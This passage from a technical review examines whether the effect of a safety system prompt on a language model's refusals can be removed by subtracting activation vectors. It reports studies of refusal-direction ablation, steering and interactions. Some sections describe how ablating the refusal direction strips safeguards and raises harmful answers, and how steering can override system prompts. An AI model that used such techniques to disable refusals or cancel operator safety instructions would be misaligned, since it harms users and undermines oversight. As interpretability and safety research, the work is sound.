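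Steering gives better evidence for a common component. Adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportion. The choice of direction changed the form of the refusal, such as an appeal to policy or a request for missing information. Ablation gave a less uniform result. Removing the safety direction largely stopped refusals on safety grounds, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that they should decline for other reasons, such as missing information. When Joad and colleagues broke the activations down into simpler features, they found a core that many kinds of refusal shared and a long tail of features specific to particular kinds.

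*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar split. Adding a direction for either "I don't know" refusals or safety refusals generally made models refuse more, and the part of each direction specific to its refusal type changed the reason the models gave.

If safety prompts act through the shared component, a vector estimated from one kind of harmful request might cancel much of a prompt's effect on another kind. The specific components would still vary, so a prompt that forbids medical advice and one that forbids hate speech could raise refusals by the same amount but shift activations in different directions.

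Refusals that a model should give and refusals that it should not are also partly separable. Wang, Hu and colleagues computed one vector from harmful requests and another from harmless requests that the model wrongly refused. They then removed from the second vector the part that pointed along the first. Ablating each vector in LLaMA-2-7B gave these compliance rates:

| Vector ablated | Harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes, set 1 | Harmless look-alikes, set 2 |
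|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| True refusal | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| False refusal | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| False refusal, overlap removed | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

The plain difference in means mixed refusal of harmful requests with refusal of harmless ones, so ablating it weakened both. Batch correction has the same problem when a batch effect overlaps with the biology. When the overlap was removed before ablation, the model answered many more harmless requests and still refused nearly all the harmful ones. A safety prompt that increases both kinds of refusal could therefore shift activations along more than one relevant direction, by different amounts for different requests.

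### Harmfulness and refusal

A model could refuse a request without representing it as harmful, or represent it as harmful and still answer it. To test whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole input, which comes after the closing marks of the chat format.

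When the model mistakenly answered harmful requests, their activations at the end of the request were close to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the input, they were closer to those of harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse. The token at the end of the request thus seems to represent mainly whether the request is harmful, and the token at the end of the input mainly whether the model will refuse.

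Another reading is that the later token also represents harmfulness and the model has misjudged these requests. To test this, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, steering should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly" if it makes the model judge the request harmful, but not if it only makes refusal more likely. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer, while steering along the refusal direction generally did not.

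*HARC* (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, they differed most in the later layers.

This weakens Zheng and colleagues' case against the idea that safety prompts improve a model's recognition of harmful requests. They took their activations at the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly represent refusal. A safety prompt could have sharpened the representation of harm at the end of the request without their plots showing it. But Zheng and colleagues could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the input, even in models that answered many of both, so some information about harm evidently remains there. Repeating the comparison at both tokens, with and without a safety prompt, would show which representation the prompt changes.

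### What acting only through the refusal direction would require

Any prompt shift splits into a part along the refusal direction and a part at right angles to it:

D(x,p) = a(x,p) r̂ + q(x,p),

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If a safety prompt changes refusal only through this direction, then q has no effect on whether the model refuses. Putting the component along r̂ back to its unprompted value should restore the model's original decisions with the prompt still in place. Giving an unprompted run the prompted value should reproduce the prompt's decisions.

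Subtracting one vector also requires the amount a(x,p) to be the same for every request, or close enough that no decision changes. Restoring the model's whole behaviour would further require q to affect nothing else the model does. That seems unlikely for a real safety prompt. In tests by Wang, Hu and colleagues, the LLaMA-2 prompt lowered five models' scores on a science quiz by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

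In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing these conditions, using a prompt that lowers refusal. They studied how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, where a refusal can do harm. Clinicians on the team wrote guidance telling the model how to respond supportively. The researchers computed a refusal direction from unrelated requests and measured how far the guidance lowered the average component along it. They then made the same change without the guidance, and reversed it with the guidance in place. The table gives the share of responses that did not engage with the person, on sets that included every disclosure the model had originally refused.

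| Model and source of posts | No guidance | No guidance, change imposed | Guidance | Guidance, change reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Reddit | 35.3% | 15.2% | 1.7% | 10.5% |
| Phi-4-mini, self-harm dataset | 37.4% | 16.3% | 18.5% | 47.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, X | 39.9% | 24.6% | 21.7% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Reddit | 34.0% | 14.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-harm dataset | 29.6% | 16.9% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
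| Llama-3.1-8B, X | 39.1% | 23.9% | 3.3% | 1.1% |

In Phi-4-mini, the refusal direction accounted for part of the guidance's effect, and random changes of the same size did not reproduce the pattern. Reversing the average change restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals on the Reddit posts and overshot the original refusal rate on the other two sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, reversing the change restored no refusals. Imposing it without the guidance lowered refusal, but so did random changes, so that result is weak evidence about the role of the refusal direction.

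The guidance also changed much more than refusal. Without it, 44.7% of Phi-4-mini's responses to the Reddit posts had at least one problem on a checklist of risks, such as inattention or inaccurate information. With the guidance, 2.9% did. After the reversal, the model refused more often again, but still only 3.7% of its responses had a problem.

A safety prompt that makes a model refuse more often might depend more on the refusal direction than the clinicians' guidance did. But Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that refusal also depends on a second direction, for a compliant persona, which is nearly at right angles to the first.

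### Models that reason before they answer

All of these accounts focus on the moment just before the answer. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, and it can decide to refuse at any point in that chain. For *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open reasoning models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, so the reasoning had influenced the decision.

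In one of the models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning was sometimes enough to predict whether the model would refuse. On a request about identity theft, it refused every time its reasoning opened by noting that someone was asking how to do this, and nearly always complied when it opened by trying to figure out how someone might do it. Ablating a refusal direction made all four models comply more often, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

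Studies of activations during reasoning differ on when the safety signal is strongest. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a linear classifier to predict refusal and found that its scores stayed high through the reasoning and dropped sharply in the final steps. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that harmful and benign requests were only weakly separated during the reasoning but clearly separated just before the answer. These findings can both be right, because the first paper measured predicted refusal and the second measured the distance between harmful and benign requests. Within the prompt itself, *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that harmful and harmless inputs were clearly separable in Qwen3-4B whether or not the model was going to reason.

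In *Self-Guard*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift that a safety prompt causes in the activations of three Qwen3 reasoning models. Their prompt had a part before the request and a reminder after it. They computed the shift on harmful requests only and, as a defence, added a multiple of it to the activations while the prompt was still present. On a standard set of harmful requests, the smallest model complied with 40.8% without the prompt, 12.0% with the prompt, and 4.8% with both the prompt and the added shift.

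The average shift therefore accounts for part of the prompt's effect, at least on harmful requests. On a test that penalises refusals of harmless requests, the same model scored 0.861 without the prompt, 0.925 with it, and 0.893 with the vector added. The prompt and the vector moved this score in opposite directions, which suggests that the average shift on harmful requests does not match the prompt's effect on harmless ones.

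Zheng, Xu and colleagues also counted how often the reasoning contained words such as "harmful" or "illegal". With the safety prompt alone, the largest model often noted a risk and then complied. This fits the view that recognition and refusal are separate, but it also makes subtraction harder. If a safety prompt leads a model to write that a request is dangerous, later tokens attend to that sentence, and correcting the activations from then on would not remove it.

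## When does a prompt's effect depend on the rest of the context?

Some instructions depend on the context by design. A pharmacy's system prompt might say, "Do not discuss doses unless the user is a nurse." The rule's effect on a question about doses depends on what the user has said about themselves, so no single vector can describe that effect, even for one fixed question.

### A rule with an exception

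To test for such dependence, a researcher can run the model on the same question four times: with both pieces of context, with each one alone, and with neither. The interaction is the effect of both together minus the effect of each alone:

I = [h(A,B) − h(none)] − [h(A) − h(none)] − [h(B) − h(none)]
= h(A,B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(none).

Here h can be an activation or a single score. If A and B each add a fixed amount, I is zero.

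Suppose the model's readiness to refuse a question about doses has these invented scores:

| Context | Refusal score | Change from no context |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0 |
| The rule | 2 | +4 |
| "I am a nurse" | −2 | 0 |
| Both | −2 | 0 |

The interaction is 0 − 4 − 0 = −4, because the nurse's statement cancels the whole effect of the rule.

If half of the dose questions come from nurses, the rule's average effect is 2. Subtracting 2 gives other users a score of 0 and nurses a score of −4, when both should be −2. The average also depends on the mix of topics. If only 10 of 100 requests are dose questions from people who aren't nurses, and the rule affects nothing else, its average effect is 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 only lowers the scores for those ten requests from 2 to 1.6, and it makes the scores for the other 90 too low by 0.4.

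Instructions can also partly cancel each other without either changing the other's effect. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering several traits at once, found a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, so adding both weakens each. The result is still a sum, so subtracting one vector would leave the other intact. The nurse rule is harder to remove because its effect changes when the other piece of context is present.

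### The problem of scale

Whether two effects add up depends on the scale used to measure them. The refusal scores above are log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of refusal. Increasing the log-odds by 4 raises that probability from 12% to 88% if the log-odds start at −2, but only from 88% to 99.8% if they start at 2.

Suppose two safety passages each add 4 to a score of −2 and together add 8, so their effects are additive in log-odds. A researcher who counts refusals would see 12% with neither passage, 88% with either one, and 99.8% with both. The interaction formula then gives 99.8 − 88 − 88 + 12, or about −64 percentage points.

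It is easy to make the opposite mistake, and miss a real interaction, when a model already refuses nearly everything. If the score starts at 5, and each passage adds 4 alone but the two together add nothing, the interaction is −8. The refusal rate would be 99.3% with neither passage or with both, and 99.99% with either one alone. A test with a few hundred requests would probably miss that difference.

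Some interactions appear on every scale that keeps the scores in order. The nurse rule moves one user's score from −2 to 2 and leaves another's at −2, so its effects on the two users differ on any such scale. The same is true when a change raises refusal in one context and lowers it in another.

Log-odds may not be the right scale either. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which studies prompts with several instructions, starts from a model in which each instruction succeeds or fails independently. A language model that follows each of two instructions 80% of the time would then follow both 64% of the time, so the effects add in log-probability. The paper also considers a logistic regression, which adds effects in log-odds, and a version of the independence model that allows for interference between instructions by measuring each one's success rate while others are present.

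Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found good evidence for log-odds in one setting. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, some of them typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic character. Before each question they placed up to 128 examples of answers in that character, and they also added a multiple of a steering vector. They modelled the log-odds of an in-character answer as

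a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the multiple of the vector, N is the number of examples, and the other symbols are fitted constants. There is no term that combines m and N, so the vector has the same effect however many examples come first. On steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

This is encouraging for subtraction because a vector and a piece of context traded off predictably. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, which can hide large differences between individual questions. The formula also failed at high steering strengths. The examples all supported the same kind of answer, whereas a conditional rule requires different answers in different contexts.

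### Directions that change with the prompt

Under the additive hypothesis, a direction that separates true statements from false ones should be the same with and without the prompt. If it changes, the prompt and the truth of the statement interact:

I = [h(true,p) − h(false,p)] − [h(true,none) − h(false,none)].

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, compared truth directions in four Llama and Gemma models. They trained linear classifiers on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France," and on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles. For arithmetic and for counting cities in a list, they became more similar in the last layers. The results were consistent when both versions ended with the same punctuation mark, so the final token did not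 explain the difference.

Directions from differently worded instructions, by contrast, were highly aligned, so adding an instruction changed the representation of truth much more than rewording it did. Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared one instruction with another, so the effect of adding or removing an instruction could be less like a fixed vector than their results suggest.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that when a direction comes from a contrast between prompts, it can depend heavily on their wording. Researchers use such directions to detect whether a model's activations differ when a prompt announces a test. Noël wrote six prompts that present a text as part of a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then put the same texts in each. Pairing each test prompt with each ordinary-use prompt gave 36 differences in means for each of ten small open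 models.

For a given pair of wordings, the directions computed from two separate halves of the texts were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Between different pairs of wordings, the similarity was 0.37, and only 27.3% of the variance in direction was common to all the wordings. A precise estimate of one prompt's vector could therefore be a poor estimate of the vector for another prompt with the same purpose.

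Noël recovered a pair's direction from a single text with a similarity of 0.99. This is weak evidence for the additive hypothesis because Noël averaged the activations over the whole prompt, including the added wording, which was identical for every text. Those shared words would make the directions agree even if the wording affected each text differently. With only the last token, the two halves still agreed at 0.98, but averages over many texts can agree closely even when the shifts for individual texts differ.

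### When a steering vector backfires

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how one vector's effect varies between inputs. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes and behaviour, each question with two possible answers, and steered the chat version of Llama-2-7B towards one of them. They computed the vectors from seven prompt templates, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples and the answer.

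Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 across templates, partly because some templates took the activation at the answer and others just before it. Yet the vectors from all seven templates changed the answers by similar amounts on average, so two vectors can have much the same effect on behaviour while pointing in quite different directions.

The averages don't show that steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun and colleagues measured the effect as a change in the log-odds of one answer against the other, but the choice of scale doesn't affect this result because it depends only on the sign of the effect.

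Vectors tended to have larger effects and fewer reversals when their training data had higher agreement and separation. Agreement is how closely the activation difference for each example aligns with the average difference. Separation is the distance between the two groups of activations along the vector, relative to their spread. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer study of the same data, argues that a fixed vector is often too simple to approximate how the model represents a behaviour.

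A similar check would suit safety prompts. If the shifts for individual requests point in many directions, their average is unlikely to work for every request. Agreement in direction would be less conclusive, because the shifts could still differ in size.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied which concepts a vector can steer. Billa applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and recorded how often the correct next word ranked first. Across 24 groups of prompts, the highest value of this accuracy at any layer predicted the strongest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For continents, the accuracy was about 0.7, and steering raised the target word's probability by 77 percentage points in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. For odd and even numbers, the accuracy was below 0.05, and the probability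 typically changed by less than one point.

The second result may depend on whether the effect is measured in log-odds or in probability. If a word's probability starts near zero, its log-odds can rise considerably while its probability hardly changes. Billa's measure applies to whole concepts, and those of Braun and colleagues apply to whole datasets, so none of them identifies the individual requests on which a vector will backfire.

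### Long conversations

A system prompt stays in place throughout a conversation while the text after it grows. The attention formula implies that this growth can change the prompt's share of attention. The added text can also change how the model represents the subject under discussion.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li et al., 2026) studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, then replayed whole conversations before asking new questions. In one conversation, a chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. By the end, the classifier rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. Its ratings of basic science answers hardly changed.

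The recent turns mattered as well as the length of the conversation. In a scripted argument over whether language models are conscious, the ratings swung back and forth as the model took each side. In the chakra conversation, the ratings moved partway back after a further exchange criticised the earlier answers. Made-up stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model appeared to have taken a role, and Gemma 3 4B showed little change even in those conversations.

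Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model just before it answered. The vector made "yes" more likely with no earlier conversation, but less likely after the chakra conversation. It worked roughly as intended after a conversation about consciousness, so long context does not always cause a reversal.

These experiments used few conversations and no safety prompts. But they show that a correction tested only on the first request in a conversation could fail later, or push the model in the opposite direction. The additive formula of Bigelow and colleagues can't represent such a reversal, because its steering coefficient is the same in every context.

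### How a model can be nearly linear and still show interactions

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) found that layers respond in similar ways to small changes at different activations. The researchers computed each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the layer's response to a small change in its input. If a layer applied the same affine map to every input, its Jacobian would be the same at every input.

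In Gemma-2-2B, the main directions of 50 Jacobians per layer were compared using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. Jacobians from unrelated inputs scored about 0.8 in the early and late layers and lower in the middle ones. For prompts about the same topic, the score in the middle layers was around 0.5. Results were similar in other models.

This doesn't conflict with the evidence of interactions. Let a be 1 if the nurse rule is present and b be 1 if the user has said they are a nurse. The refusal scores then follow the formula

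score = −2 + 4a(1 − b).

The formula is linear in either variable while the other stays fixed, but the variables still interact. The score has slope 4 in a when b = 0 and slope 0 when b = 1, so the interaction is −4. A linear approximation made for one user would therefore give the wrong answer for the other.

A linear approximation is also most reliable for small changes, but Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that changing the prompt had a large effect in the last layers. Skifstad and colleagues studied changes only to the final token, so their Jacobians leave out a system prompt's effect on all the other tokens.

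In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied larger movements by tracing paths between activations and measuring where the layers stretched or compressed those paths. Activations from real text lay in compressed regions, which they call basins, separated by stretched regions. The layers tend to shrink small disturbances within a basin, but they pull apart activations on opposite sides of a boundary between basins.

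One study of Llama 3 8B Instruct found one basin for refusal and another for compliance along the refusal direction. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. This could explain why the same vector has little effect on one request but reverses the model's decision on another that starts closer to the boundary between the basins.

The distance to the boundary varies between inputs, so Finlayson and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each one. When they steered English text towards Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did. The basins are less certain evidence about prompts, because several of the experiments removed nearly all the surrounding context to isolate the effect of the perceptron layers.

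### Later layers that respond to an edit

An edit can also lose part of its effect because later layers counteract it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, a layer's update often points partly against the update just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The next layer fully reversed the contribution in some directions and reinforced it in a smaller set of others.

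The corrections varied with the text. They were more common at numbers and punctuation than at many ordinary words, and each token had about one more of them for every extra 1,000 tokens of context. The same subtraction could therefore have different lasting effects at different points in a conversation. A constant correction would be easy to allow for. For example, if the next layer always reversed a third of an edit, subtracting 4.5 would have a lasting effect of 3.

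Such corrections occur in ordinary processing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews other research that found later parts of a model also partly compensate when an experimenter deletes a component. Proposed causes include the normalisation step, which rescales activations, and a small number of specialised neurons.

An interaction can return in later layers even after an edit removes it exactly at one layer. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merging models, applied the four-run formula to activations and erased the interaction partway through the model. Later layers rebuilt it to 99% of its original size, in almost the same direction. The study did not combine prompts, but later layers could similarly rebuild the nurse rule's interaction if an edit erased it while the rule and the nurse's statement both stayed in the context.

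Instructions also act through several layers at once. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) copied activations from the end of an instruction into a run that had the question but not the instruction. They tested how much this helped the model find the answer, and the gain from copying two layers together was often larger than the sum of the gains from copying each alone. One of their measures was 1 divided by the answer's rank, a scale on which moving from second place to first counts five times as much as moving from tenth to fifth. That unevenness could make the layers appear to interact, but they found the same pattern in the model's raw scores for the answer.

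Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that an instruction helps determine which later components process the question. If a safety prompt works this way, its later effects would depend on what those components do with each request. Testing one layer at a time could underestimate how much each layer contributes in combination with others.

Finally, a model can recover from steering partway through its answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that steered five models towards topics unrelated to the user's question. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, sometimes interrupted its answer with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering continued. The smaller models rarely did so. Removing a safety prompt's effect might not trigger this kind of recovery, because it need not send the answer off topic. If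 recovery does occur, tests on small models alone would probably miss it.

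## Have interventions on activations cancelled a prompt when tried?

The closest test on safety prompts is in an appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from several chat models, and some of the models still gave few harmful answers when a safety prompt was present.

### Safety prompts without the refusal direction

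Arditi and colleagues gave each model 159 harmful requests and used a classifier to judge the answers. The attack success rate is the share of requests that received a harmful answer. The figures below are for models without their refusal direction:

| Model | No system prompt | Qwen's default prompt | Llama-2 safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | – | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0% | – | 6.9% |
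| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | – | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2% | 78.0% | – |

Qwen's default prompt, "You are a helpful assistant.", has no safety content. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to about 127 of the 159 requests with no system prompt and about 36 with Meta's safety prompt. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to about 119 with no system prompt and about 120 with Meta's.

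Removing the refusal direction r̂ sets the component along it to zero for every token, with or without a prompt, so the prompt can't change that component. If the prompt shift is a r̂ + q, only q remains. The 57-point drop in Llama-2 7B must therefore come from q, so the safety prompt can protect the model without changing the component along r̂.

That second route would be hard to detect in the intact model. Llama-2 almost never answered these requests under its default prompt, and Zheng and colleagues found that its chat version refused their harmful requests even without a system prompt. The prompt seemed to have no effect until the model's main safeguard was removed.

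Arditi and colleagues also ran the two 7B models under 12 system-prompt conditions. One had no system prompt, one had an empty prompt, and the rest ranged from "Be helpful and safe." to a paragraph that made safety the top priority. The attack success rate averaged 30.0% for Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

Llama-2's average is about 26% over the ten runs left after excluding those with no prompt and with Meta's full prompt. That is close to the 22.6% with Meta's full prompt, so Llama-2 does not seem to depend on that exact text, which it may have seen in training. But three of the ten prompts were shortened versions or extracts of Meta's, and the large standard deviation means that some prompts protected the model much less than others.

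The refusal direction is thus a poor substitute for the prompt's own shift, at least in Llama-2. This experiment removed only the general refusal direction. Subtracting the prompt's mean shift might cancel more of the prompt's effect, because that shift would also include the average of q.

The measurements could also explain part of the apparent second route. The attack success rate counts harmful answers, so a prompt that made Llama-2 answer evasively would lower the rate without causing refusals. The chat formats Arditi and colleagues list for estimating the refusal direction contain no system prompt. With a safety prompt present, the model might represent refusal along a somewhat different direction, as truth directions changed when Poulis and colleagues added an instruction. The Llama-2 and Qwen models also date from 2023.

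### Why Llama-2 and Qwen might differ

One explanation for the Qwen result is that the safety prompt affects Qwen only through the refusal direction, so removing the direction also removes the prompt's effect. Another is that the prompt hardly affects Qwen. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to run intact Qwen with and without the safety prompt. Even then the difference might be small, because intact Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to only 7.0% of the requests under its default prompt.

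Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 may simply be more responsive to system prompts. Later models do differ in this respect. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules about format, wording and style, with one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. With no conflicting rule, every model followed the rule at least 94% of the time. When the rules conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

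Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest figure. Both it and Qwen2.5-7B followed the system prompt's rule less often than one would expect from how they handled the same two rules in a single user message. Llama-2's responsiveness to system prompts is therefore a poor guide to that of later Llama models. It is uncertain whether any of this applies to safety rules, since Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose rules that a program could check.

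Removing the refusal direction still has a large effect in some newer models. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on 487 requests. It refused 93.4% of them before they removed the direction and 3.5% or 7.0% afterwards, depending on which tokens they used to compute the direction. These figures don't measure how much a safety prompt would have protected the altered model.

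### Restoring refusal after the context has weakened it

Researchers have also tried to cancel a context that makes a model refuse less. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) studied conversations in which questioning a proposition weakened the model's refusal. In 99 of 105 conversations, questioning lowered the activations' component along the refusal direction. When a later turn reaffirmed the proposition, the model endorsed it again, but that component recovered only partly.

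The researchers tried to restore refusal in 13 selected cases by changing the activations. After questioning and reaffirmation, a correction restored refusal in 11 of the 13. After questioning alone, where the refusal component started lower, the same correction restored refusal in none. Adding a shift along the refusal direction restored it in 11 of the 13, while a random shift of equal size restored it in one.

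These cases are a clear example of the same correction succeeding in one context and failing in another because the starting points differ. Because they were selected, they can't give a reliable success rate for conversations in general.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measures more precisely how much refusal depends on a single direction in the activations. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate on 64 harmful prompts from 93.8% to 6.3%. In another test, disabling a set of internal connections that contribute to the direction lowered the average log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the component along the refusal direction raised the log-odds to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss.

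That is strong evidence that a single component can control refusal under those conditions, though the paper does not claim that all refusal works this way. But in Llama-2, a safety prompt still protected the model after the refusal component was removed. Both results can be right if the intact model relies mainly on that component and the prompt adds another route to refusal.

### Steering against an explicit request

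Outside safety, the most direct test of a vector against a prompt comes from programming. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) computed a difference-in-means vector for each of five pairs of alternatives, such as Python and C++. They then asked three models for one alternative while steering towards the other.

The vector often overrode the written request. It worked best for common choices, such as Python and the numerical library NumPy, and less consistently for rarer ones, such as CuPy, a similar library for graphics processors. It overrode requests most easily in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where results also varied most between targets. It affected Llama-3.1-8B only moderately.

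The success with common choices is weaker evidence of cancellation than it seems, because all three models already preferred Python to C++ and NumPy to CuPy when given a neutral prompt. If a prompt asks for C++ and the steered model writes Python, the output doesn't show whether the vector cancelled the request and returned the model to its default, or pushed the model towards Python regardless of the request.

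Measuring the model's usual mix of languages would help to distinguish cancelling a prompt from pushing the model towards another language. Suppose a model writes Python for 85% of neutral requests and C++ for the rest. Cancelling a request for C++ should bring Python back to 85%, whereas a strong push towards Python might raise it to 100%. Rahman and colleagues measured how often the output matched the target language, which shows how well steering controls the output but not whether it cancels the prompt. They also found, in tests with neutral prompts, that too much steering made the code repetitive or incomplete.

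An attempt to make a model obey its system prompt had a less specific effect. Zeng (2025) noted in *Who is In Charge?* that Llama-3.1-8B often ignored the system prompt's priority but readily followed an instruction that the prompt attributed to a majority of people. Zeng subtracted the average activation for system-user conflicts from the average for majority-minority conflicts. Adding the resulting vector should have made the model treat the system prompt more like a majority opinion.

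The test asked for the capital of China. When the system prompt required fewer than 5 words and the user wanted more than 30, stronger steering shortened the answer. When Zeng swapped the two instructions, stronger steering still shortened the answer, which brought it closer to what the user wanted. A random vector of equal size also shortened some answers under the original instructions.

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of role. A simpler reading of this test is that the vector shortens answers. Either way, testing only the first arrangement would have wrongly suggested that the vector restored the system prompt's authority.

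Balp-Straffon and colleagues had more success on the same model with a direction based on which instruction the model followed. They trained a classifier for each of four conflicts, such as bulleted against numbered lists, to predict from the activations whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user. Adding the average of the four classifiers' directions raised the share of usable answers that followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. They tested each conflict twice, swapping which rule was in the system prompt. The share rose above 65% in six of the eight combinations and hardly changed in the other two.

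Another direction separated the two outcomes more accurately but raised compliance to only 15.6%. A direction that predicts whether the model will follow the system prompt may therefore do little to change the outcome. In one setting, 27.6% of outputs passed the check for following the system prompt, but 98.3% of all outputs were repetitive loops. Counting only coherent answers removed these false passes.

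These experiments strengthened system instructions, and reversing the intervention might not weaken them equally well. Llama-3.1-8B already followed the user's instructions in most of these conflicts, so it would also be a poor model for showing that a vector can cancel a system prompt.

### Two sets of instructions in one system prompt

A long system prompt can contain several sets of instructions, and a researcher may want to change the influence of one without losing the others. *One Skill Takes Over* (Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad, 2026) tested a version of this with skills, which are instruction files that tell a coding agent how to do a particular job. The system prompt contained two skills for the same job. For example, one might require a note about a software change to state the risk of the change, and the other might require the note to name the affected component.

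The researchers wrote skills for 16 jobs, each skill containing six rules, and used a program to check whether models followed each rule. Models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was the only one loaded, but 61% to 62% when a second skill for the same job was also loaded. In 45% to 78% of outputs, depending on the model, the model followed all the rules found only in one skill and none of those found only in the other, even though these rules were compatible.

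To test whether steering could make the models follow the losing skill, they computed a direction from cases where the first-listed skill had won and cases where the second had, leaving out the job under test. Adding this direction in favour of the losing skill reversed 38% to 49% of takeovers on three small models, compared with 0% to 3% for random directions. But the models followed both skills in at most 13% of the steered outputs, and on Llama-3.1-8B a random direction produced such outputs just as often.

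A reversal resembles cancelling the winning skill in that the output follows the losing skill as if it were alone. However, Razmara and colleagues based the direction on which position had won, and they did not compare the steered outputs with outputs from a prompt that lacked the winning skill. A direction computed for the specific job did no better than its random control, which is discouraging for attempts to isolate one passage's influence.

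Changing the text worked much better than steering. When each file ended with one example that followed both skills, takeovers fell to between 1% and 15% on the six models tested. The models were therefore able to follow both sets of rules, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why steering failed. Similarly, a vector meant to cancel a safety passage in a product prompt could also disrupt instructions that the operator wants to keep.

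### Where steering can replace a prompt

Steering produces some kinds of behaviour better than others. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared it with written instructions on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. A language model scored how well the answers showed the intended behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Steering | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
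| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a general tendency but does not easily supply the specific knowledge needed to imitate a person. If so, a vector should reproduce a general reluctance to answer harmful requests more easily than a detailed policy with exceptions. A safety prompt can contain both, so subtracting a vector might remove the reluctance but leave parts of the policy in force.

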